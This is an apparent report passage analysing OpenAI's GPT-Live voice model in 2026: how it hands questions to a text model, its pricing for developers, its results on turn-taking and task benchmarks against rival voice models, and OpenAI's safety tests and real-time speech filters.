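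Both systems begin the same way. A speech recogniser transcribes the user continuously. When the speech model reaches a sentence that needs outside information, it produces a special retrieval token, and the text model starts processing the transcript. Meanwhile, the speech model says an opening that doesn't depend on the answer, such as "Let me check the timetable for you", and continues with the facts once they arrive.

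The two systems differ in how they feed facts into the speech model. MoshiRAG compresses the text into vectors and adds them, frame by frame, to the vectors for the user's voice. Go and colleagues see three problems with this: compression can blur exact details such as a time or a large number, a long answer takes many frames to deliver, and the speech model might mistake the information for something the user said.

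Context Spanning inserts the uncompressed text into the stream of words the speech model produces. Two tokens mark where the insertion begins and ends. During the insertion, the model's voice stream is silent and a steady tone replaces the user's audio, which signals to the model that nobody is speaking.

Each inserted token takes up a frame, but the conversation doesn't have to pause for 80 ms per token, because the words already exist and the model can process them all in one pass. When a model writes its own words, it must generate each one before it can choose the next. An ordinary step took 34.7 ms on the researchers' hardware. Inserting 256 tokens raised that to 62.0 ms, within the 80 ms available before the next frame. Inserting 600 raised it to 86.1 ms, which is slightly too long.

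The insertion also uses up memory. Go and colleagues trained their model on stretches of 3,000 frames, or four minutes. A 256-token answer takes up as much space as about 20 seconds of talk, so a dozen such answers would fill the whole window.

To measure the results, the researchers recorded two things for each question: whether the text model supplied a correct answer, and whether the speech model then said a correct answer. Both systems used GPT-4.1 as the text model here:

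| Test | Moshi alone | MoshiRAG: supplied | MoshiRAG: spoken | Context Spanning: supplied | Context Spanning: spoken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 22.8% | 86.8% | 78.2% | 91.1% | 83.8% |
| WebQuestions, general knowledge | 26.6% | 77.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 66.7% |
| SVAMP, simple arithmetic | 9.7% | 80.5% | 61.1% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 2.1% | 70.8% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 67.4% |

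Outside help made a large difference to both. Moshi solved almost none of the school maths problems, while Context Spanning correctly answered two-thirds of them, though its training included no maths questions.

Some of the text model's correct answers were lost before they reached the user. On the school maths problems, MoshiRAG lost 27.6 points this way and Context Spanning lost 8.3, which fits the argument that compression blurs numbers. But on WebQuestions, Context Spanning lost 12.7 points and MoshiRAG 8.8, so inserting plain text is not always better.

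The method of insertion may not explain all of the difference in results, because Go and colleagues also started from PersonaPlex, a newer model related to Moshi, and wrote out all numbers as words in training. They prepared GPT-4.1's answers in advance and inserted them after a fixed 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for MoshiRAG. In a live system, the delays would be less regular.

Their system performed less well when it had to use tools. In 100 scenarios, it completed 47% of the tasks, more than MoshiRAG (28%) but fewer than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime (60%) and Google's Gemini Live 3.1 (54%). It took 5.8 seconds to finish a task, about a second less than GPT-Realtime.

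It also became worse than PersonaPlex at taking turns. It broke into 86.1% of the pauses in synthetic speech, up from 58.4%, and replied after 89.9% of finished turns, down from 99.2%. It used backchannels six times as often, but it also took over the conversation more often when it should only have said "mhmm". The researchers trained it on artificial dialogues with frequent backchannels, and this data, more than the insertions, may have caused much of this.

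In GPT-Live, as in both of these systems, the voice model determines when to send a request for help. KAME, which Go and colleagues mention, instead calls its text model at regular intervals, whatever the conversation is about. This avoids missed requests but wastes a lot of computation.

OpenAI hasn't explained how text gets into GPT-Live, but its documentation suggests a gradual process. OpenAI writes that a running session adds new context "over time", and that the program gets a confirmation only when the conversation reaches the estimated end of the insertion. That sounds closer to MoshiRAG's delivery over many frames than to a single pass, but the wording would fit other designs too.

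### Does delegation close the gap between voice and text?

Delegation works around the voice-text gap more than it closes it, because it moves difficult work to a text model without making the voice model better at reasoning. The voice model's age matters less because the text model can be OpenAI's latest. Speech input matters less because the text model reads a transcript, at least in the developer version. The text model can also work for longer while the voice model continues the conversation.

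This is good enough for many purposes, since someone who asks a science question cares whether the answer is right, not which model worked it out. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* argues that delegation may matter more in the long run than full-duplex speech, because GPT-Live benefits from every new text model and "never has to pick between responding quickly and thinking hard".

That last claim goes too far. The voice model can say something quickly, but the user still has to wait for the answer. If GPT-5.5 needs 30 seconds, the conversation can continue in the meantime, which is better than silence when there is something else to talk about but helps very little when a driver needs to know which exit to take.

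Delegation also depends on how well the voice model identifies questions it can't reliably answer itself. Whether the 4:10 or the 4:25 train gets to Leeds first sounds like an easy question, but answering it requires adding up journey times. The user gets the right answer if the voice model identifies this and hands the question to the text model, but otherwise it may answer "the 4:10" straight away. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-Live fails to delegate when it should, or how well it answers without help.

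The results for MoshiRAG and Context Spanning show two more points where accuracy can be lost. The text model didn't always supply a correct answer, and the speech model didn't always repeat a correct answer accurately. A missing answer could come from a misheard question, an error by the text model or a speech model that never queried the text model, and the published scores don't separate these causes. GPT-Live has the same stages, though it may well lose less accuracy at each one than a research system with seven billion parameters.

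There is also a loss that accuracy tests would miss, on questions that depend on how the user sounds. A person learning French might ask, "Did I say that right?" A transcript would show the correct words whether the accent was perfect or terrible, so only the voice model can judge the pronunciation. GPT-Live can answer such questions only as well as its voice model can, and a newer text model won't help.

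A voice model that reasoned as well as the best text model would close the gap completely. GPT-Realtime-2 is OpenAI's attempt at this, but more reasoning still means a longer wait. Until such a model can reason during a conversation without falling silent, delegation seems more practical for a consumer product.

### Limits at launch and what has changed

GPT-Live could do less than Advanced Voice Mode in some respects when it came out. OpenAI kept the old modes available for people who needed the missing features. By the end of October 2026, it had removed some of the limits:

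| Limit on 8 July | Later change |
| --- | --- |
| No live video or screen sharing | None; users must still switch to Advanced Voice Mode on a phone |
| No plugins or connected apps | OpenAI added both on 23 September |
| Foreign accent or gaps in fluency in some languages | OpenAI improved accents and added voices on 15 October |
| Not in the desktop app | OpenAI added it on 23 July |
| Not available to developers | OpenAI released it on 10 September |

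Video is the most noticeable omission, since OpenAI had said in July that it was working to add it "soon". The company has not explained the delay. In the developer version, GPT-Live's audio model can't process images, so a program has to send a picture to the text model, which returns a description. This works for a photograph of a train ticket but would work badly for live video, because the text model would have to keep describing a changing scene, and each description would arrive late. If ChatGPT uses the same arrangement, that could explain why video is harder to restore than plugins were.

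Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* that users of the desktop version could talk to their computers and have ChatGPT complete tasks hands-free. According to OpenAI's help page, a user can direct several agents, programs that work through a task on their own, in one conversation. The September update brought a similar feature to phones and the web through ChatGPT Work, where a user can ask aloud for a presentation or a spreadsheet. If the user hangs up before the task is done, the task continues in text.

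When a plugin action needs the user's approval, the user has to tap a button on the screen, because ChatGPT doesn't accept a spoken "yes". Somebody who is cooking or driving can ask ChatGPT to send an email but can't approve it without touching the phone. OpenAI would need another way to get approval on any device without a display.

The help page lists several other weaknesses that remained at the end of October. GPT-Live works best with one person and may answer when people are talking to each other, so the friend at the railway station who says "there's a bus" could still get a reply. Long pauses and background noise can still make it interrupt. A user can ask it at the start to stay quiet until called on, but it may still speak. It also doesn't use the preset personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT's text chats.

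In September, OpenAI also changed the time limits. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, lost access to GPT-Live-1 and got up to three hours a day of the mini version. Plus subscribers got three hours a day of GPT-Live-1, and Pro subscribers got 15 hours or unlimited use, depending on what they paid. Plus and Pro users who reached their limit no longer moved to the mini version.

GPT-Live-1.1 replaced the first version in ChatGPT on 15 October. Free and Go users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. GPT-Live-1.1 had more natural accents and a wider range of phrases to tell the user that it was searching. The new voices included ones for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish.

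Developers got GPT-Live-1.1 on 19 November, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). OpenAI claims the new version follows instructions better and handles letters and digits more reliably, according to *OpenAI开放GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A customer service call often depends on an order number, and one wrong digit sends the text model to the wrong order.

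### What a call costs a developer

OpenAI charged developers $0.05 a minute for the GPT-Live-1 voice model at its September release. Developers pay separately for the text model behind it, which can be OpenAI's or another company's.

Charging by the minute suits a full-duplex model, which has to process every frame even when nobody is talking. It also makes the voice part of a bill easy to predict. The text part depends on how often the voice model calls the text model, how much of the conversation the program sends each time, and how long the text model reasons.

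Take a ten-minute call to a travel company in which the voice model asks for help five times. Suppose each request contains 3,000 tokens of instructions and transcript, and the text model produces 400 tokens in return. The company uses GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million of output, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026):

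| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice model | 10 minutes × $0.05 | $0.500 |
| Text model, input | 15,000 tokens × $1 per million | $0.015 |
| Text model, output | 2,000 tokens × $5 per million | $0.010 |
| Total | | $0.525 |

The voice accounts for about 95% of the cost here. GPT-6.1 Sol, at twice Terra's prices, would raise the total only to $0.55. But if hard questions required Sol to reason at length and produce 5,000 tokens per request, the text model would cost $0.28 and the whole call $0.78. These figures exclude the telephone line and any fees for tools such as web search.

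At the developer price, the 15 hours of conversation allowed each day on the $100-a-month Pro plan would cost $45. A subscriber who used the full allowance would exceed the price of the subscription on the third day. Hardly anyone talks to ChatGPT that much, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below what it charges developers.

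## What tests show about GPT-Live and rival voice models

In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode about three times out of four, and it answered hard questions far more accurately. Outside researchers could not connect their test software to GPT-Live until OpenAI released it to developers on 10 September 2026, and their results are less favorable. By December, GPT-Live-1 was among the better voice models but did not rank first on any of Artificial Analysis's main measures. In blind comparisons, people liked it about as much as a turn-based model OpenAI had released in February.

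### How Full-Duplex-Bench scores turn-taking

Many of the published figures on interruptions come from Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of tests that mostly play recorded speech to a voice model and record what it says and when. Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, introduced the first version, with 727 recordings of four situations:

| Situation | Recordings | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
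| The user pauses mid-turn | 216 real, 137 synthetic | Low takeover rate |
| The user finishes a turn | 119 real | High takeover rate, short delay |
| The user talks at length | 55 real | Low takeover rate, with well-timed backchannels |
| The user interrupts the model | 200 synthetic | High takeover rate, relevant reply, short delay |

The takeover rate is the share of recordings in which the model takes the floor. For each recording *i*, TO(*i*) is 0 if the model stays silent or only gives a backchannel, which here means a sound shorter than one second with fewer than two words. It is 1 if the model says anything else. For *N* recordings,

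takeover rate = (TO(1) + … + TO(*N*)) / *N*

A user might say "Find me a train to Leeds that gets in before", pause, and then say "six". A model that speaks during the pause scores 1, which is a fault. A model that speaks after "six" also scores 1, but there it is correct. Neither rate means much alone, because a model could get a perfect 0% on pauses by never speaking, or a perfect 100% on finished turns by talking constantly.

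The delay matters too, because the pauses from real conversations last 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, and a model that waited for just over a second of silence before replying would not interrupt any of them.

For backchannels, the researchers compare the model's timing with that of people who listened to the same speech and said "hmm" or "yes" whenever it felt right. On average, about 59 people responded to each turn, which gives a distribution of suitable moments instead of a single correct one.

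### Which sounds should stop a model

Version 1 covers only one kind of sound that can reach a model while it is talking, the interruption. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, added three others that a model should ignore. They made the remarks to another person quieter and slightly muffled, as if the user had turned away from the device, and made background speech quieter still. The percentages show how often each model did the right thing:

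| Sound | Right response | Recordings | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | Nova Sonic | Freeze-Omni | Moshi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user interrupts | Answer | 200 | 78% | 33% | 24% | 72% | 50% |
| The user says "mhmm" | Carry on | 99 | 70% | 93% | 98% | 80% | 6% |
| The user speaks to someone else | Carry on | 100 | 2% | 99% | 90% | 25% | 19% |
| Other people talk nearby | Carry on | 100 | 4% | 30% | 98% | 25% | 7% |

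OpenAI's model, from December 2024, was the best at answering interruptions but the worst at ignoring everything else except backchannels. It stopped after about 0.2 seconds on average in all four situations, so it seems to have reacted to any sound it heard. If the friend at the railway station had said "there's a bus" to the user, the model would probably have answered the friend. Amazon's Nova Sonic talked through nearly all background speech, but also through most real interruptions.

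The 70% result for backchannels makes OpenAI's model look better than it would have felt to use, because the test counts a model as carrying on even if it stops and then resumes its sentence. This stop-and-start reading made Emma click her tongue.

Version 2 replaced the recordings with an automated examiner that holds a multi-turn conversation and scores how well the model handles corrections and keeps track of details. The examiner adjusts its pace to the model, so two models may face different interruptions at different moments, as Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *EchoChain*.

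### Using tools while people hesitate

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) again used recorded speech, but this time gave the models tasks to complete. Twelve people recorded 100 requests through everyday microphones, with natural hesitations and changes of mind. A speaker might ask for a flight to New York, then switch to Boston in the same request. The model had to call the right software functions with the right details, and any wrong call or detail failed the task.

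| System | Pass@1 | Time to the answer | Requests answered | Spoke before the user finished | Answered without cutting in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 60% | 6.89 s | 96% | 13.5% | 83% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 4.25 s | 78% | 19.2% | 63% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 7.26 s | 92% | 14.1% | 79% |
| Cascaded system | 45% | 10.12 s | 100% | 33.0% | 67% |
| Grok | 43% | 6.65 s | 94% | 25.5% | 70% |
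| Ultravox 0.7 | 41% | 8.40 s | 96% | 47.9% | 50% |

The last column combines the two before it, treating the interruption rate as a share of the answered requests.

No system was best on every measure. OpenAI's model was the most accurate and interrupted least often. Google's newer model was the fastest by more than two seconds but left 22 requests unanswered. The cascade answered every request but was the slowest. It used GPT-4o as its text model, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what a cascade with a 2026 model could do.

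GPT-Realtime completed only six more tasks out of 100 than Gemini Live 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead was larger when people corrected themselves. It completed 59% of those tasks, compared with 35% for Gemini Live 3.1 and 18% for the cascade. All the systems struggled with requests that needed several steps. GPT-Realtime completed 75% of easy tasks and 43% of hard ones.

In 88% of its responses, Ultravox tried to hide delay by saying something like "let me check on that" before giving any information, but it often said this while the user was still talking. The test's functions returned their results instantly, so users of every model would wait longer with a real booking service.

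### What happens after an interruption

A model can stop promptly when interrupted and still get the rest of the conversation wrong. Modi and colleagues built EchoChain to measure this, and they describe three ways models fail. All three can be illustrated with a user who asks for trains to Leeds that arrive before six and then interrupts the reply.

The user says "only direct ones", and the model agrees but keeps listing trains with a change. The researchers call this contextual inertia. In interruption amnesia, the model switches to direct trains but drops the earlier limit and includes one that arrives at 6:20. In objective displacement, the user adds a request, such as "and is there a café at the station?", and the model answers it but never finishes the list of trains.

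None of the real-time voice models the researchers tested passed more than half the cases. The models probably fail less often in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for difficult cases and, when one model failed, replayed the same exchange to the others.

The researchers also ran a sample of 48 conversations with and without the interruption. Failures fell from 92 to 55 when nobody interrupted, which suggests that interruptions cause many failures but that much of the difficulty lies in the tasks themselves.

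### How the kind of conversation matters

People use many more backchannels in a chat than in an argument, so a model that does well in one may do badly in the other. *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 hours of recorded conversation between voice actors in six styles: casual, task-oriented, instructional, collaborative, argumentative and narrative. Three people labelled every segment. The researchers then had 14 systems mark when a turn had ended and when a listener had taken the floor.

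The systems found the ends of turns about equally well in every style. False alarms about interruptions varied greatly by style and were most common in casual talk, which had 5.2 backchannels a minute compared with 3.1 in arguments. In the whole collection, the labellers agreed on 7,917 backchannels and 1,151 interruptions, so a system that mistook one backchannel in ten for an interruption would produce almost 800 false alarms.

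The strongest system, which predicts who will speak next, detected 94.5% of interruptions but typically took 0.99 seconds to do so. It detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a delay of 0.37 seconds. People usually started speaking 0.15 seconds before the other person had finished, even when the researchers excluded interruptions. No system could match that timing without many false alarms.

### OpenAI's own results for GPT-Live

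*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that OpenAI's July launch figures compare GPT-Live only with its predecessor. In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time and GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. The background model was GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's description of the test does not specify the reasoning setting.

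A three-to-one preference is strong evidence of a better product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of full-duplex speech, because GPT-Live could also use a much newer text model.

The other tests measured accuracy. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, BrowseComp requires finding obscure facts online, and Tau3 is a set of simulated customer service calls from the same family as τ-Voice. OpenAI used its own variant of the telecom calls, with a simulated customer run by its latest reasoning models. The Tau3 figures are approximate:

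| Test | GPT-Live version | Background model | GPT-Live | Advanced Voice Mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | GPT-Live-1, High | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high effort | 84.2% | 45.3% |
| BrowseComp | GPT-Live-1, High | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high effort | 75.2% | 0.7% |
| BrowseComp | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-5.5 Instant | 31.6% | 0.7% |
| Tau3 Telecom | GPT-Live-1, High | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high effort | 65% in 385 s | 30% in 385 s |
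| Tau3 Telecom | GPT-Live-1, Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | 37% in 225 s | 30% in 385 s |

The biggest gains are on work that GPT-Live delegates to the text model. The Tau3 results show this most clearly because both GPT-Live-1 rows use the same voice model. With the quick text model, GPT-Live-1 scored only about seven percentage points higher than Advanced Voice Mode on tasks solved, but it finished 160 seconds sooner. Switching to the slower text model added another 28 points but eliminated the time savings.

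OpenAI published a second set of results with the developer release in September. It reported that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra running in the background at medium reasoning effort, came first on Tau3, which now covered airline, retail and telecom calls. OpenAI used the same background model for a separate test of 97 banking tasks, and Terra at low effort for the tool-use test from Full-Duplex-Bench v3.

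OpenAI also said that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. That test mostly measures when a model speaks and how it reacts to sounds, so this claim is more informative about the voice model than the accuracy scores are.

### GPT-Live on an outside leaderboard

The 30-point lead almost disappears in Artificial Analysis's version of the test. GPT-Live-1 scored 97.3% with the text model Sol in the background and 94.9% with Astra, while GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 95.7% at its high reasoning setting and 92.7% at its minimal one. Depending on the versions compared, GPT-Live-1 ranges from 4.6 points ahead to 0.8 behind.

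The two results can both be right, because Artificial Analysis uses only part of Full-Duplex-Bench. It tests pauses, finished turns, interruptions and the user's backchannels, but not background speech, remarks to other people or the model's own backchannels. OpenAI's December 2024 model did very badly on background speech and remarks to others, and a turn-based model has little chance to say "mhmm" during a user's turn. These situations and the faster replies that OpenAI mentions probably account for much of the 30 points.

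When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its overall index in June, this score made up a third of it. The current index replaces it with two measures from calls with real people. By December, the score no longer separated the leading models very well.

The table shows GPT-Live-1 next to some of its strongest rivals on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Preference is an Elo score, a rating that rises when people choose a model over its opponent:

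| Model | Spoken puzzles (Big Bench Audio) | Full-Duplex-Bench subset | Customer service (τ-Voice 2.0) | Preference | Tasks completed with real callers | First sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phonic 1.1, High | 99.5% | not listed | 82.8% | 1,051 | 93.0% | 0.80 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 1,062 | 94.8% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, High | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 949 | 90.8% | 0.39 s |
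| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 984 | 88.3% | 1.34 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 89.0% | 97.3% | 59.3% | 1,001 | 90.2% | 1.24 s |

In a test of customer service calls, GPT-Live-1 with Astra is effectively tied with Gemini 4 Live, and Phonic 1.1 is ahead of both. The test has 150 tasks, and each model attempts each task three times. GPT-Live-1 ran under slightly different rules from the others. Its voice model received extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool use to the text model, and the simulated caller generated its speech in real time.

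Replacing Sol at low effort with Astra at medium effort raised the score by 15 points with the same voice model. A company that attributes the 74.5% to GPT-Live-1 alone and pairs the model with a cheaper text model will probably be disappointed. OpenAI's guide *Voice agent evaluation* advises developers to judge the sound and flow of a conversation separately from its content, because either can fail without the other.

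GPT-Live-1 with Astra scored 90.1% on the short puzzles, below the 95.8% of GPT-Realtime-2.1, which does its own reasoning. This is surprising because Astra is a far stronger model than the puzzles require. Replacing Sol with Astra changed the score by only about one point. The voice model may have answered some puzzles itself, or the hand-over may have introduced errors. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how often GPT-Live-1 delegated.

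### What people preferred in blind calls

The preference scores come from calls in which a person completes the same errand, such as booking a dental check-up, with two unidentified models and then has to choose one. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a turn-based model half a year older than GPT-Live-1, is fixed at 1,000 points. GPT-Live-1 scored 984 or 1,001, so people liked the two about equally. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning scored highest, at 1,078.

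On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people would choose the Google model over GPT-Live-1 about 61 to 63% of the time. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, from before GPT-Live joined it, gave margins of error of 27 to 30 points either way for models with about 700 conversations each. Google's lead is probably real, but the gap between GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 could be zero.

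OpenAI's 75.7% would be a lead of nearly 200 points on the same scale. But its raters compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode, a weaker model that is not in this ranking, and they talked for five to ten minutes. A short errand with a clear goal, such as ordering a pizza, gives a model fewer chances to benefit from saying "mhmm" or waiting while someone thinks. GPT-Live may well be more pleasant for long chats than for such errands, but nobody has published a blind test comparing it with its rivals in long chats.

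Preference also doesn't follow accuracy closely. The popular Gemini 3.1 Flash Live completed only 74% of its tasks, while GPT-Live-1 completed 88 to 90%.

### Timing, whispering and longer talks

The most detailed outside test of GPT-Live is by He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*. They played the same synthetic user speech to seven systems and scored up to 221 items for each. They recorded GPT-Live on 11 September, the day after its developer release, with GPT-5.5 in the background. These are the shares of items that five of the systems passed:

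| | GPT-Live | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | PersonaPlex | Cascade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a backchannel during a long turn | 60% | 10% | 50% | 83% | 5% |
| Did not speak in a 1.5-second pause | 77% | 87% | 46% | 75% | 0% |
| Replied on time after a finished turn | 97% | 93% | 96% | 18% | 100% |
| Kept going after the user's "mhmm" | 97% | 50% | 83% | 77% | 100% |
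| Answered an interruption | 93% | 90% | 100% | 93% | 23% |
| All timing items | 86% | 70% | 77% | 68% | 49% |
| Spoken tasks | 68% | 70% | 72% | 18% | 76% |
| Whispered when asked | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions in long conversations | 85% | 67% | 88% | 30% | 75% |

GPT-Live had the best timing overall. Its clearest advantage over GPT-Realtime-2.1 was in giving and handling backchannels. It gave them much more often, and the user's "mhmm" derailed one of its 30 answers, compared with half of GPT-Realtime-2.1's. The cascade's perfect score for handling the user's backchannels means little, because it doesn't listen while it speaks.

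The 50 spoken tasks included logic puzzles, counting down and staying quiet while a user thinks aloud. That is too few tasks to rank the three commercial models or the cascade. GPT-Live kept quiet and then answered correctly in 7 of 10 thinking-aloud tasks. No system corrected a grammar mistake while the user was still speaking, even when the researchers allowed a full second.

GPT-Live recognised what a quiet or loud voice implied but rarely adjusted its own. It gave a suitable answer to 9 of 10 whispered or shouted requests, such as one for a reminder while a baby is asleep, but never lowered its voice in reply to a whisper. When the user asked it to whisper, it did so in 2 of 10 cases, compared with 8 for Gemini. The researchers measured this from the audio, so a model could not pass by saying "I'll whisper" in a normal voice.

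The long conversations had 22 to 24 turns and included questions designed to catch models inventing or forgetting facts. For example, the user might plan a shopping trip and then ask which store to go to, without ever having named one. GPT-Live answered 44 of the 52 questions correctly and Gemini answered 46. GPT-Realtime-2.1 failed 17, ten of them because it gave no reply. The user asked for replies of under ten words, so these conversations are a fair test of memory over a short errand, but they don't show whether GPT-Live stays coherent for half an hour. A Gemini model wrote the conversations and judged the answers, which may have slightly favoured Google.

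### How delay can look like patience

The 86% timing score depends on the connection the researchers used. They timed each system where the user would hear it, and GPT-Live's audio arrived there about 1.5 seconds later than its server's clock indicated. By the server's clock, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses instead of 7, and its overall timing score fell to 56%.

Suppose the user says "gets in before", pauses for 1.5 seconds and says "six". If the model starts talking half a second into the pause and its voice takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, the user hears it half a second after resuming. The test checks only whether any of the model's words reach the user during the pause, so it counts this as waiting, even though the model has talked over the end of the sentence. On a faster connection, the same behaviour would count as an interruption.

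This result seriously qualifies OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Voice "now waits instead of jumping in" when someone takes a moment to think. It is more consistent with OpenAI's help page, which warns that long pauses can still make GPT-Live interrupt. But 30 spliced sentences are a small sample, and the instructions He and colleagues gave the commercial models may have made them more likely to interrupt. The instructions asked the models to correct grammar on request, and some of what GPT-Live said during pauses was unrequested correction, such as advice about a comma.

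Some early starts are also harmless. GPT-Live replied 0.1 to 0.5 seconds early to 21 of 30 finished turns, by the server's clock. A reply fails the test if it starts more than 0.05 seconds early, but the people in Jiang and colleagues' recordings typically started 0.15 seconds early.

The 56% can't be compared with the scores of GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini, because those models' servers don't report the time and nobody can remove the delay from their results. These models may have the same problem. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) found it in older commercial models, using 300 pauses from real, unscripted conversations, during which the listener had stayed silent.

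GPT-Realtime from August 2025, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice stayed silent at no more than 2% of these pauses when the researchers used silence-based turn detection. Grok's first words came 3.9 seconds after the pause began. The typical pause lasted 0.97 seconds, so the speaker had usually resumed by then, and this is the only reason Grok appeared to interrupt least. PersonaPlex and Moshi, the two full-duplex models, stayed silent at 22% and 39% of the pauses. With OpenAI's semantic detection, GPT-Realtime still stayed silent at only 5% of them, and its replies came about six seconds after the speaker had resumed.

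Bastani and Modarressi triggered a reply whenever the detector registered silence, so their result covers only what the models did in that setup. They did not test GPT-Live. Testing it on the same pauses, with the server's timestamps, would be the best check on He and colleagues' finding.

### What recorded callers leave out

In most of these tests, the recorded user carries on when the model interrupts, because a recording can't react. A real person may stop, repeat the sentence or start speaking faster to keep the floor, and each reaction makes the next turn easier or harder. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) describes tests in which pairs of full-duplex models talked freely to each other. A model's results depended on its partner and the task as well as on the model itself, so scoring one side alone could mislead.

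The simulated callers in τ-Voice do react, but a language model plays them by reading a transcript of what the voice model said, so they wouldn't detect a strange accent or a voice that broke up. Artificial Analysis's blind calls use live people, who can hear the voice and react to it, which is a good reason to give those calls more weight than small differences on automated tests.

*Instruct-FD* (2026), a test of whether models follow instructions about turn-taking, left out GPT-Realtime because its interface needs the user's side to signal an interruption. Seeduplex, ByteDance's voice model, isn't in InteractionBench or on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, so it can't be compared with GPT-Live on the same terms.

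Companies that use GPT-Live see how real customers react, but their published results are much weaker evidence. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-learning app, cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. Learners often stop to search for a word, so a model that is better at waiting would help them a great deal. But the announcement doesn't include Speak's definition of an interruption, the number of lessons it counted or how often the old systems interrupted. An 80% drop could mean going from 50 interruptions per 100 turns to 10, or from 5 to 1. Yelp reported "meaningful improvements" in how its phone assistant handled calls, but gave no figure. OpenAI chose both customers for the announcement, and it is unlikely to have included a company with disappointing results.

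## Safety tests and safeguards for GPT-Live

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Live handled requests for help with illegal acts far better than Advanced Voice Mode and responded better to people who talked about harming themselves. Results were less clear for emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot for company or support. On prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored slightly lower in that category than the older model.

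### Checking speech while the user hears it

A company can hold back a written reply until a filter has checked it, or remove it from the screen a moment later, but it can't take back words the user has already heard. At 173 words a minute, a filter that needs two seconds to spot a problem lets about six words through. Delaying all the audio by two seconds would solve this, but every reply would start two seconds later.

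A faster filter has to act on unfinished sentences. "You should take all of those pills" is alarming to tell someone in distress, but the model might be about to add "back to the pharmacy". A filter that reacts at once will cut off some harmless answers, but waiting will let some harmful ones through.

Backchannels also carry a risk, because a user who says that the neighbours are sending messages through the television could easily take the model's "mhmm" as agreement.

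OpenAI checks both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. When the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. OpenAI also adapted ChatGPT's existing offer of a crisis helpline to voice for conversations about self-harm.

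OpenAI has not published how long these checks take, how much a user typically hears before a check takes effect, or how often they stop a harmless conversation. Ending the call stops someone from getting instructions for a crime, but it could leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to, so the helpline matters more in that case.

### The two sets of test prompts

The system card compares each GPT-Live model with its predecessor on two new sets of prompts. For the first, OpenAI took audio from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations, checked their permissions and removed personal details. It then transcribed the audio, had the model respond and judged whether the response was safe. For the second, it used its safety policies to generate prompts aimed at rare and difficult cases, then converted the prompts into speech.

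OpenAI does not define the scores in the card. In a 2025 addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI had language models grade each reply and reported how often the reply did not break the relevant policy. The GPT-Live scores probably work the same way, so that 0.82 would mean 18 unsafe replies in 100. Each cell below gives the older model's score first and the GPT-Live model's second:

| Category | Real users, GPT-Live-1 | Real users, mini | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, mini |
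| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
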